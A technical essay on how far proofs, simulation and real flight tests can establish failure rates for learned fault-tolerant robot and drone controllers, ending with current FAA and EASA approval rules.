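The calculation is the same as in the zero-failure test, with an error above Λ counted as a failure. The team took 600 measurements on the wheeled robots, so with 95% confidence, at least 99.5% of further errors will be no larger than Λ. For the four-legged robot, the team took 100 measurements, which lowers that share to 97% at the same confidence. The team continued to 2,400 measurements on the wheeled robots, and the Λ from the first 600 did exceed the 99.5% cutoff.

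They then added a random error of size up to Λ to every step of the model and simulated their controllers in random obstacle courses. Each accepted controller had a success probability of at least 99%, with 95% confidence. The paper reports 500 simulated runs in the text and 300 in a caption, but either number is enough to support this result. On hardware, the wheeled robots completed all 40 test runs and the four-legged robot completed all 10. The hardware runs alone support an upper limit on the failure probability of 7% for the wheeled robots and 26% for the four-legged robot.

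The simulated 99% is not guaranteed on the hardware, partly because Λ covers only a single step. A run can last 200 steps, and if each step independently has a 0.5% chance of exceeding the gap, 63% of such runs contain at least one step that does. At the four-legged robot's rate of 3%, nearly every 200-step run does.

The simulation also draws a fresh random error at each step, and random errors partly cancel. In one dimension, with nothing correcting them, 100 random errors of up to Λ typically add up to about 6Λ. Actuator faults tend to cause steady errors instead, and a machine that always pulls slightly to the left could be off by 100Λ after the same number of steps. A worst-case proof over all errors up to Λ would cover this steady pull, but a simulation with random errors would almost never produce it.

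*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) replaces the single number with a function γ(x, u), so the gap can be larger in some states or for some commands. An earlier version of the method assumed the simulator had no randomness. A controller based on that version had to steer a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, from one fixed start past obstacles to a target. The robot collided in 44 of 1,000 runs because the simulator, Gazebo, adds noise.

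The new version of the program runs the simulator 1,000 times for each command at each point of a grid of states and averages the results. It fits γ to the difference between these averages and the mathematical model, then adds margins for sampling error and for the space between grid points. The controller treats γ as the largest possible disturbance. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs from the same starting point, which supports an upper limit of 0.3% on the probability of collision from that point.

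The 95.95% in the paper's guarantee is the confidence that γ bounds the gap, not the share of runs in which the robot avoids obstacles. The bound applies only to the average motion. In a corridor, half the runs could hit the left wall and half the right while the average path ran safely down the middle. Sangeerth and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave a guarantee for the actual path to future work.

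The confidence figure also has a weakness, because the proof bounds the sampling error for one state and one command at a time and doesn't account for the 441 commands and many grid points that must all be right at once. The margins are probably wide enough to make up for this in practice, since the permitted sampling error is about four times the standard error, even with a deliberately high estimate of the noise.

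The size of the gap is more puzzling. The published γ allows a position error of about 0.112 per step of 0.01 seconds, during which the robot can move at most 0.01. No controller can guarantee that a robot will avoid obstacles when the disturbance is eleven times as large as the robot's movement, so the tested controller must have used other numbers or a procedure missing from the paper. Akella and colleagues' Λ for the wheeled robots, 0.198, also exceeds the largest movement their model allows in one step. This Λ combines metres and radians in one distance, so much of it may be error in heading.

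The 2026 experiments use the Gazebo simulator in place of a real machine, so the gap measures how closely the equations match Gazebo. Sangeerth and colleagues leave measurements on real machines for later.

### After the actuator fails

Neither study measured the gap with a faulty actuator, and there is little reason to expect a gap measured on a healthy machine to hold after an actuator fails. If one rotor fails on a 1.15 kg drone in hover, the drone loses about 2.8 newtons of thrust. Within a tenth of a second, its vertical speed changes by 0.24 metres per second and it starts to tip over. The gap measured on the healthy drone would cover that change only if the model of the healthy drone had been equally inaccurate.

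The four-legged robot shows another way for the gap to change. Akella and colleagues compared the unicycle model with the robot's body and its built-in walking controller together, and that controller corrects small errors a thousand times a second. With a limp knee, the robot might not walk at all. It would then fall, and a modest Λ could not describe how far its motion differed from the unicycle's.

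A better approach is to put the fault into the plant model and measure the remaining gap with the fault present. For a quadcopter with one healthy mode and four modes with a dead rotor, 600 measurements per mode would total 3,000. But the procedure relies on random commands, which are harmless to a slow wheeled robot but would quickly crash a drone on three rotors. Engineers could instead record errors while a fault-tolerant policy flies the damaged drone, but those measurements would cover only the states and commands that this policy produces, so a retrained policy would need new ones. The formula also requires independent samples, and successive errors in one flight are not independent. Akella and colleagues drove their robots to a new random place between measurements for this reason.

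A measured gap can still be used as an alarm. If errors above Λ should occur in at most one step in 200, three such errors in a row are strong evidence that the machine no longer matches the model. But the alarm comes after the fault, and the drone still needs a controller that works on three rotors.

### Does success in simulation predict success on hardware?

The best recent comparisons of simulated and real performance come from robot arms that handle objects, because researchers can run the same policy many times in both settings. The arms' motors work normally, and the policies rely on cameras, so mismatched lighting and textures also contribute to the differences. The results still show how far a simulated success rate can be from the real one.

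In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), every policy succeeded more often in simulation than on the real arm, by 9 to 31 percentage points. When the same episode was run in both, the outcomes matched in 56% to 91% of cases, depending on the policy. In 57 of the 67 disagreements, the policy succeeded in simulation and failed on the real arm. One policy put an object in a bin in all 9 simulated episodes but in only 3 of 9 real ones, largely because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one and slid away.

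Simulated success rates can be higher or lower than real ones, and engineers can't tell which without real trials. *SO-101 Bench* recommends treating simulated rates as an upper limit on real ones, but other papers report real rates above the simulated ones. In *DREAM* (2026), which rebuilds the real scene in a simulator, simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 points lower than real success. *SimFoundry* (2026) reports a policy that stacked dishes successfully in 100% of real trials and 34% of simulated ones.

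Simulators do better at ranking policies. *DREAM* found correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 between simulated and real success rates on its two tasks. *SimFoundry* found a correlation of 0.88 on its dish-stacking task, and the simulator ranked the policies in the correct order. Each of these results rests on only three policies, and a random ordering of three is correct one time in six. A larger comparison of eight policies, cited in the overview *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), found a correlation of 0.989 with a video-based simulator.

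Correlation also depends on the simulator. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) measured a correlation of only 0.237 for a rope-threading task in the widely used simulator IsaacLab. A stripped-down version of the paper's own simulator, built from scans of the real objects, reached 0.832.

Simulated crash rates can correlate perfectly with real ones and still be wrong, as they would be if every policy crashed ten times as often in reality as in simulation. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) therefore scores simulators separately on whether they match real success rates and whether they preserve rankings and patterns of failure. A correct ranking is enough to choose between two fault-tolerant policies, but showing that a drone crashes in fewer than 1% of rotor failures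 requires an accurate crash rate.

### Adding a few real trials

Real trials can correct the level. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, present a method called SureSim that runs the policy in many simulated scenarios and repeats a small random selection of them on the real robot. In its simpler form, the estimate of real success is

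(average over N simulated runs) + (average of real minus simulated outcome over n pairs).

Suppose that 90% of 1,000 simulated runs succeed. In 40 further scenarios run both ways, the policy succeeds 36 times in simulation and 30 times in reality. The correction is −6/40, or −15 percentage points, so the estimated real success rate is 75%. The method gives a confidence interval that is valid however inaccurate the simulator is. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same approach and assigns about nine tenths of the permitted error to the correction, where the uncertainty is greatest. For two robot-arm policies, Badithela and colleagues needed 20–25% fewer real trials than a method without simulation required.

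Whether the simulated runs help depends on how often the pairs agree. With n pairs and many more simulated runs, the variance of the estimate is about (q − b²)/n, where q is the share of pairs with different outcomes and b is the difference in success rates. Using the real trials alone gives a variance of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the real success rate, and this is at most 0.25/n. For the policy in *SO-101 Bench* whose paired outcomes agreed only 56% of the time, q is 0.44 and b is at most 0.31, so q − b² is at least 0.34. This is more than 0.25, so adding simulation this way would make the estimate less precise. *When the World Is the Test Suite* notes that SureSim's low-correlation experiment showed no gain over real trials alone.

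When failures are rare, a simulator has to be even better at predicting which particular flights will crash to be useful. If a policy fails in 1% of real trials, p(1 − p) is 0.0099. A simulator that predicts half of those failures and raises an equal number of false alarms disagrees with the real outcome in 1% of pairs, so q − b² is 0.01 and the simulated runs don't help.

Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, use the simulator differently. Their method tests each candidate value μ₀ for the real success rate with an imaginary bet. Each real trial has an outcome y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and multiplies the stake by

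1 + λ·(y − μ₀),

where λ is the size and direction of the bet. If μ₀ is the true rate, the expected stake never changes, so by Ville's inequality it has at most a 5% chance of ever growing twentyfold. The method rules out every μ₀ for which it does. Several simulators set λ, and those that have predicted earlier trials well get more influence. A bad simulator leads to poor bets and a wider interval, but the interval remains valid, and engineers may stop after any trial. Chen and Weng demonstrate the method only on synthetic examples.

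Even perfect bets need at least 29 trials to rule out a success rate of 90%, the same number the zero-failure test requires without a simulator. The largest bet that can't drive the stake below zero is λ = 1/0.9. With that bet, each success multiplies the stake by 1/0.9, so it takes 29 successes in a row to reach twenty times the original stake.

The same limit applies to paired trials. The real failure probability is at most the simulated one plus the probability that a run succeeds in simulation and fails in reality. Showing with 95% confidence that this second probability is below 1% takes at least 299 pairs, unless the method assumes something about the simulator. With fewer pairs, a machine that fails 1% of the time for reasons the simulator doesn't model would pass the test more than 5% of the time. For a quadcopter with a dead rotor, that means 299 real flights on three rotors without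 a crash.

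## Can either method give a failure rate in service?

To estimate crashes per flying hour, an operator needs to know the controller's failure probability, how often actuators fail, how often the aircraft crashes with nothing broken, and how often faults outside the fault model occur. Neither a proof nor a simulation supplies all of these numbers.

### Adding up the rate

The failure rate in service is

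R = Σ λ_i · q_i + R_healthy + R_other,

where

- λ_i is the number of faults of type i per operating hour;
- q_i is the probability that such a fault leads to a system failure before the machine has stopped safely;
- R_healthy is the rate of system failures with all actuators working;
- R_other is the rate of system failures after faults outside the fault model.

The sum treats faults as rare, so that two unrelated ones hardly ever occur in the same flight.

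Suppose that a drone has 10⁻⁴ actuator faults per hour, or one in 10,000 hours. The fault model covers 95% of them, and the policy crashes after 5% of those. The remaining faults are always fatal. Leaving aside crashes of a healthy drone,

R = 10⁻⁴ × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1) = 9.75 × 10⁻⁶ per hour,

which is about one crash in 103,000 hours. The faults outside the model make up one fault in twenty but cause just over half of the crashes.

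If engineers trained a policy and proved that it never crashes after a modelled fault, the crash rate would still be 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. If they instead extended the fault model to 99% of faults and left the policy unchanged, so that it still crashed after 5% of modelled faults, the rate would be almost as low, at 5.95 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

Studies of fault tolerance can easily overlook crashes of a healthy drone, and tests put only a loose limit on their rate. Suppose that engineers simulate 459 half-hour flights without faults and see no crash. At 99% confidence, the crash probability is at most 1% per flight, or about 0.02 per hour. That limit is 2,000 times the total rate calculated above. The true rate may be close to zero, but showing this would take millions of simulated hours. The YFQ-42A crash, which General Atomics traced to a miscalculated weight and centre of gravity, would count towards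 this fault-free crash rate.

### From hours to control steps

Proofs by abstraction use a fault probability per control step. A rate of λ faults per hour in a controller that runs K steps a second corresponds to

p = λ / (3,600 · K).

At 50 steps a second, 10⁻⁴ faults an hour is about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per step. The pendulum and cart-pole benchmarks repeat commands with a probability of 0.2 per step, which at the same speed would be 36,000 faults an hour, or 360 million times as many. A repeated command is a much milder fault than a dead motor, and a bad connection might well disturb commands many times an hour, but the 0.2 does not come from measurements of any machine. The rotor fault rate in Ireland and colleagues' simulated missions, 1% per minute, is about 0.6 an hour, which is also far above 10⁻⁴.

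If the fault probability in a MOSAIC proof is unrealistic, an engineer with a measured fault rate could keep the boxes and recalculate only the bounds. The boxes depend on which faults are possible, and the program uses the probabilities only when it works backwards from the horizon to calculate the bounds.

A proof's short horizon is a harder problem to fix. An hour at 50 steps a second contains 180,000 steps, or about 25,700 windows of seven steps. If a proof allows a failure probability of one in a million per window, the probability of a failure within the hour can be as high as 2.6%. This limit holds only if the drone is inside the verified starting region at the start of every window.

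### Starting the test with the fault

At 10⁻⁴ faults an hour, only one half-hour flight in 20,000 contains a fault. If engineers simulated 459 flights at this natural fault rate, there would be a 98% chance that none contained a fault, so a clean result would be almost no evidence of fault tolerance.

If testers put a fault in every flight, 459 flights without a crash limit q, the probability that a fault causes a crash, to 1% at 99% confidence. Multiplying that by 10⁻⁴ faults an hour gives at most 10⁻⁶ crashes an hour from this type of fault. This takes far less testing only because the fault rate is already known. Establishing the same limit by flying and waiting for faults would take 4.6 million hours without a crash.

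Other operators can also use a result that assumes a fault has occurred. An operator with more reliable motors can multiply the same q by a lower λ. If a study reports only one crash rate for flights with and without faults, other operators can't adjust it to their own λ unless the study gives enough detail to work out the separate rates.

For the two conventional controllers discussed earlier, published tests imply at 95% confidence that q is at most 13.9% for Zhou and colleagues' drone and 1.5% for Sun and colleagues' final controller. If such faults occurred at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, the corresponding upper limits on the crash rate would be 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Both limits assume that faults in service would occur across the same mix of drone positions and speeds as in the simulations.

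The horizon has to extend until the machine is safe. Zhou and colleagues' drone needed nearly 3 seconds to steady itself after losing a rotor. At 50 steps a second, that is about 150 steps, and a five-minute flight home adds another 15,000. A bound over seven steps therefore can't serve as q for this drone, but a certificate function with no time limit could, as could simulated flights that continue until landing.

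### Fault rates from the field

The fault rate has to come from real machines. If a fleet has 10 motor faults in 100,000 hours, the estimated rate is 10⁻⁴ an hour, with a 95% interval from 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.84 × 10⁻⁴. This is fairly precise, but the formula needs a separate rate for each type of fault. If two of the ten faults were motors stuck at a constant speed, the interval for that type runs from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, so the upper end is 30 times the lower. For a new design with 3,000 fault-free hours, the data give only an upper limit, and the rule of three puts the 95% limit at 10⁻³ an hour.

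The crash rate's upper limit must account for uncertainty in both λ and q. If each of two limits is wrong with probability at most 2.5%, both are right with probability at least 95%. At 97.5% confidence, the fleet's fault rate λ is at most 1.84 × 10⁻⁴ an hour, and q is at most 0.80%, based on 459 flights with a fault but without a crash. Multiplying these limits gives at most 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ crashes an hour from motor faults, with 95% confidence.

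A brief search found no public figures for motor, servo or speed-controller faults per flight hour in small drones. Manufacturers with large fleets presumably have these figures but little reason to publish them. When a member of the public asked about the expected lifespan of an Amazon delivery drone, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replied that this information was proprietary.

Engineers without field data can use a reliability handbook, which lists a basic failure rate for each kind of part and factors for temperature, load and environment. They multiply each part's rate by its factors, then add the results. The same search found no comparison of such predictions with observed rates for drone actuators, so it's unclear how much to trust them. If the handbook rate is ten times too low, the calculated crash rate from modelled faults will be too low by the same factor, however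 tight the proof of q.

### Faults with a shared cause

Linked failures, such as a broken blade that hits a neighbouring rotor, need their own term in the sum. If a quadcopter has 10⁻⁴ rotor faults an hour and 2% of them also disable a second rotor, double faults occur at 2 × 10⁻⁶ an hour. A policy that handles only single faults would probably crash after nearly all of these double faults.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli accept that hardware components can reasonably be assumed to fail independently if they have separate housings, separate power supplies, electrical isolation and enough shielding. The motors of a small drone typically share a battery and a frame, and often a circuit board. They may also come from the same production batch and get wet in the same rain.

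For software, Butler and Finelli reject the assumption. Engineers can have three teams write the same program separately and let the three versions vote on every output. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two or more fail together on about

3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹²

of inputs. With one input a second, that is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, the probability of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1%.

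Experiments have found that versions of a program tend to fail together. In the best-known one, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs each. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Butler and Finelli note that such experiments work only with fairly unreliable programs, because reliable ones produce no joint failures to count.

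Their example of a reliable program shows how a long test can mislead. Each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so two independent versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, and the engineers might conclude that the versions were independent.

The same problem arises when engineers pair a learned policy with a second one as a backup. If both policies were trained in the same simulator, any error in the simulated weight, motor lag or fault model affects both, even if the second network was trained from a different random start.

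### Policies that wear out their motors

λ depends partly on how hard the policy works the motors, but the formula treats it as a property of the hardware. A simulated motor normally doesn't overheat or wear, so training in simulation doesn't discourage violent commands unless the reward includes a penalty for them. In the standard formula for ball bearings, expected life is inversely proportional to the cube of the load, so increasing the load by a quarter roughly halves the expected life. Rapid changes of speed also heat a motor's windings and drive electronics.

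An aggressive policy can therefore win every fault-tolerance test and still crash more often. Take the drone from the first calculation, with 10⁻⁴ faults an hour and a 5% crash probability after a modelled fault. A second policy reacts faster and crashes after only 3% of modelled faults, but its commands double the fault rate. Its crash rate is

2 × 10⁻⁴ × (0.95 × 0.03 + 0.05) = 1.57 × 10⁻⁵ per hour,

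compared with 9.75 × 10⁻⁶ for the gentler policy. Tests that begin with the fault can't reveal the difference. Engineers would have to compare motor currents and temperatures during ordinary flight, preferably on the real machine. The search controller of Habib and colleagues, which slows the drone's spin by running one rotor at full speed and cutting two others, is the kind of design where a fault rate measured in gentle flight may not apply.

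Load also affects when faults occur. Suppose that a drone spends 10% of its time in hard climbs, during which motors fail ten times as often, and that it crashes after 50% of faults in a climb and 2% of faults in level flight. If engineers inject faults at uniformly random times, the drone will crash in 6.8% of runs. In service, more than half of the faults would occur in climbs, and the drone would crash after 27% of all faults. To get the right average, the test has to inject faults in proportion to how often they occur in each phase of flight. A verified worst-case bound doesn't need this correction, as long as its starting region includes the climbs.

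### Three billion hours without a crash

All these difficulties would disappear if engineers could simply fly the machine for long enough and count. To support a rate of R with confidence 1 − δ, they need

T ≥ ln(1/δ) / R

hours without a system failure, which at 95% confidence is the rule of three again:

| Failure rate to be shown, per hour | Failure-free hours at 95% confidence | Time for 1,000 machines running day and night |
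|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342 years |

A large delivery fleet could check a rate like the 9.75 × 10⁻⁶ above, but only once it was in service. Butler and Finelli call a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour ultrareliable and argue that testing can't establish one. Their main example requires a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, which allows only 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input for a program that handles ten inputs a second. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

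They also examine whether repairs make testing more efficient. Developers who fix each error as they find it can plot the falling failure probability and extrapolate. In one of their examples, the probability fell from 0.98 per input after the first fix to 0.00077 after the sixth. Extrapolating from the fitted line, 23 errors would have to be removed before the program met the requirement, and finding the last of these would take 340,000 years. Across the six programs they analysed, this time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Retraining a policy on its failures follows the same pattern, with the common failures disappearing quickly and each remaining one taking longer to find.

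Butler and Finelli dismiss faster testing as a solution for flight control, where inputs arrive at least ten times a second and checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. They calculate that a system with only one input a day could be tested in 1.32 years if each input took a tenth of a second.

Simulators have weakened that objection. If a drone simulator ran a thousand times faster than real time on each of a thousand processors, it would complete 3 billion hours in 125 days. But those hours would only put a limit on the crash rate in the simulator. If some effect missing from the simulator causes one crash in a million real flight hours, all 3 billion simulated hours could pass without a crash, and the claimed rate would be a thousand times too low. The gap between simulation and reality therefore limits how low a failure rate simulation can establish, and measuring that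 gap precisely enough again requires real flight hours.

### Adding a proof to the test hours

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argue that the reliability required of critical software is often near or beyond the limit of what can be achieved, and more often still of what can be demonstrated. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall that a requirement of less than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour or per cycle prompted the 1993 paper. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability levels that can be scientifically justified are "relatively modest".

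A Bayesian calculation shows how modest. It starts with a probability distribution for the unknown failure rate and updates it with the test result. If the engineers begin with no information, in the sense that every rate is equally plausible, the chance that a machine with T failure-free hours survives another t hours is

T / (T + t).

After 10,000 failure-free hours, the chance of a failure in the next 10,000 is 50%, and the chance of running another million hours without one is 1%.

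To claim much more than that, engineers have to begin with real evidence, which a proof could provide. Let d be their probability that the proof doesn't hold for the real machine because the plant model, the fault model or the proof itself is wrong. Assume that the machine never fails if the proof holds, but if it doesn't, nothing is known about the failure rate.

The calculation then uses whichever failure rate would make matters worst. A very high rate would almost certainly have caused a failure during the test, and a very low one does little harm. The worst rate is close to 1/T. For small d, this puts the expected failure rate after T failure-free hours at no more than about

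d / (e · T), with e = 2.718.

Statisticians call this approach conservative Bayesian inference. With d = 1% and 3,000 hours of testing, the limit is 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Without the proof, the expected rate after the same test would be 1/3,000, or 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. The effects of the proof and the testing multiply, so a proof that deserves 99% trust lowers the failure rate we can claim by as much as about 270 times more testing would.

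To reach a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ an hour, the engineers would need 3.7 million failure-free hours with a doubt of 1%, or 370,000 hours with a doubt of 0.1%. A large fleet could log 370,000 hours, but someone would have to justify the 0.1%. One way would be to check how often earlier proofs of this kind held on real machines. If 100 proofs had all held, the rule of three would support a doubt of about 3%. Supporting 0.1% would take 3,000 proofs, all of which held. Proofs for neural controllers with faulty actuators have no such record. The errors in published formulas and the mismatched fault models described in earlier sections suggest a doubt well above 1% for a first attempt.

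Assuming that the machine never fails if the proof holds is also optimistic. A bound of 5% on q, for instance, still allows failures at a rate of up to 5% of λ, which the engineers have to add.

The same doubt can give a smaller upper limit on the crash rate when a learned policy has a simple proved backup. Suppose that the learned policy needs the backup after 5% of faults, which tests can establish, and that the engineers have a doubt of 1% about the backup. The chance that a fault ends in a crash is at most 5% × 1%, or 0.05%. At 10⁻⁴ faults an hour, that adds at most 5 × 10⁻⁸ crashes an hour.

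Butler and Finelli object to multiplying probabilities when two programs may both fail on the same difficult input. Here the second factor is the probability that the backup has a flaw at all. Whether it has one doesn't change from one fault to the next, so it is independent of when the learned policy needs the backup. However, the calculation needs the true values of both factors. If the engineers are unsure of both for the same reason, such as a possible wrong weight in a shared file, the uncertainties are linked and the product may be too low. The switch to the backup also has to work, and happen while recovery is still possible.

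Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Where they can, engineers who only follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk. For a small drone, where a useful target might be 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶ failures an hour, this position is more practical than treating failure rates as beyond reach.

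### What regulators accept in 2026

Aviation authorities require that any failure condition that would destroy a large aeroplane be extremely improbable, which the guidance to rule 25.1309 defines as about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. The rule also requires that no single failure cause such a condition. If actuator faults occurred at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per flight hour, no more than one in 100,000 could destroy the aircraft, including faults that nobody had modelled.

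Manufacturers show this by analysis, combining the failure rates of components. The guidance doesn't assign a probability to software errors. Instead, developers follow a controlled process, usually the one in the standard DO-178C, which gets stricter as the consequences of an error get worse. Flight testing isn't meant to demonstrate these failure rates. US rules, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, require at least 150 hours for one part of the certification flights, or 300 hours with a new type of turbine engine. Even if nothing fails, 150 hours can only support an upper limit of 2% per hour on the failure rate.

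For some small drones, the FAA now relies on flight tests instead of the analysis. The FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2022) apply to Amazon's MK27-2, an electric delivery drone that weighs up to 89 pounds (40 kg). One pilot may supervise 20 of these drones. The FAA (2022) issued similar criteria for the Wingcopter 198 US. A standard practice from ASTM (2020) lists the conditions for this approach, which include electric power, flight no higher than 400 feet and no flights over open-air crowds.

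Amazon has to fly the drone across its whole range of speeds, weights and weather, including the most adverse combinations. No flight may end in a loss of control, a departure from the permitted area, an emergency landing outside the recovery zone or a failure to complete the flight as planned. When a commenter asked what percentage of failures was acceptable, the FAA answered that no failures were acceptable. The report also has to include every flight by a drone that has begun the tests, which prevents anyone from selecting only good results, a problem described in the section on simulated runs.

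The criteria don't set the number of hours required. The FAA agrees on the details with each applicant and expects fewer hours for a drone that sprays rural fields than for one that delivers parcels in a city. Another commenter asked whether the tests were meant to meet a numerical safety target, and whether a reliability analysis could shorten them. The FAA replied that applicants should demonstrate reliability by accumulating successful flight hours and that it did not intend to require analysis. It also rejected a pilots' association's request to apply the 25.1309 standards, because the drone is smaller and less complex. Amazon would therefore get no stated reduction in flight hours for a verified bound.

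Under a separate requirement, Amazon must show by test that losing a propulsion unit doesn't make the drone lose control or leave its permitted area. The test must cover the most critical phase of flight, with the highest number of drones per pilot. A controlled landing is enough. Amazon has to demonstrate continued flight after a propulsion fault only if it wants approval for that capability.

This is the same idea as starting every simulated run with a fault, but the criteria don't specify how many times to repeat the test. Three tests without a failure would limit the failure probability to 63% at 95% confidence, and 29 would limit it to 10%. Testing in the most critical phase gives more assurance than these limits alone, because a drone that survives the worst case will probably survive easier ones. But the applicant has to know which phase is worst, which isn't always obvious for a neural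 policy.

The criteria treat a learned policy like any other software. The applicant must test all software that could affect safety, record every change to it and keep a log of defects. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) suggested requiring a structured development process for critical software. The FAA declined, saying it would test the drone as a whole.

In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for drones that fly beyond the pilot's sight, which the US Department of Transportation describes as performance-based. Manufacturers would show compliance with FAA-approved industry standards and receive an "airworthiness acceptance" instead of traditional certification, according to Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the final version has been under government review since 10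 July 2026 and that the FAA has until 7 December to issue it.

In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA separates systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in operation, and it favours starting with low-risk uses. The roadmap contains principles and planned work, but no method for approving a neural flight controller. The policies in the earlier sections stop learning before they fly, so they belong to the easier category.

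European guidance is more detailed. EASA (2026) sorts AI in aviation into four levels. Level 0 systems only process information, level 1 covers assistance, level 2 covers cooperation, and level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention in real time. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), these cover levels 1 and 2 and systems trained by supervised and unsupervised learning, and a second proposal planned for 2026 will apply them to particular areas of aviation.

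A neural policy that sets rotor speeds 50 times a second probably falls outside that first proposal, because it is usually trained by reinforcement learning and no human can step in between commands. EASA covered both reinforcement learning and level 3 in a draft of its AI concept paper, which it released on 3 June 2026 for ten weeks of comments. The draft is guidance and not yet a rule.

EASA's summary of its approach gives no failure rate for learned systems. EASA asks applicants to define where and how the system will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, and test the system in normal, abnormal and borderline situations. Applicants must also link this evidence to the aircraft's safety assessment and monitor the system for falling performance in service. EASA also says that AI cannot lower safety expectations, so the existing numerical targets would presumably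 still apply to an aircraft with a learned controller. The summary doesn't explain how to show that the controller meets them.
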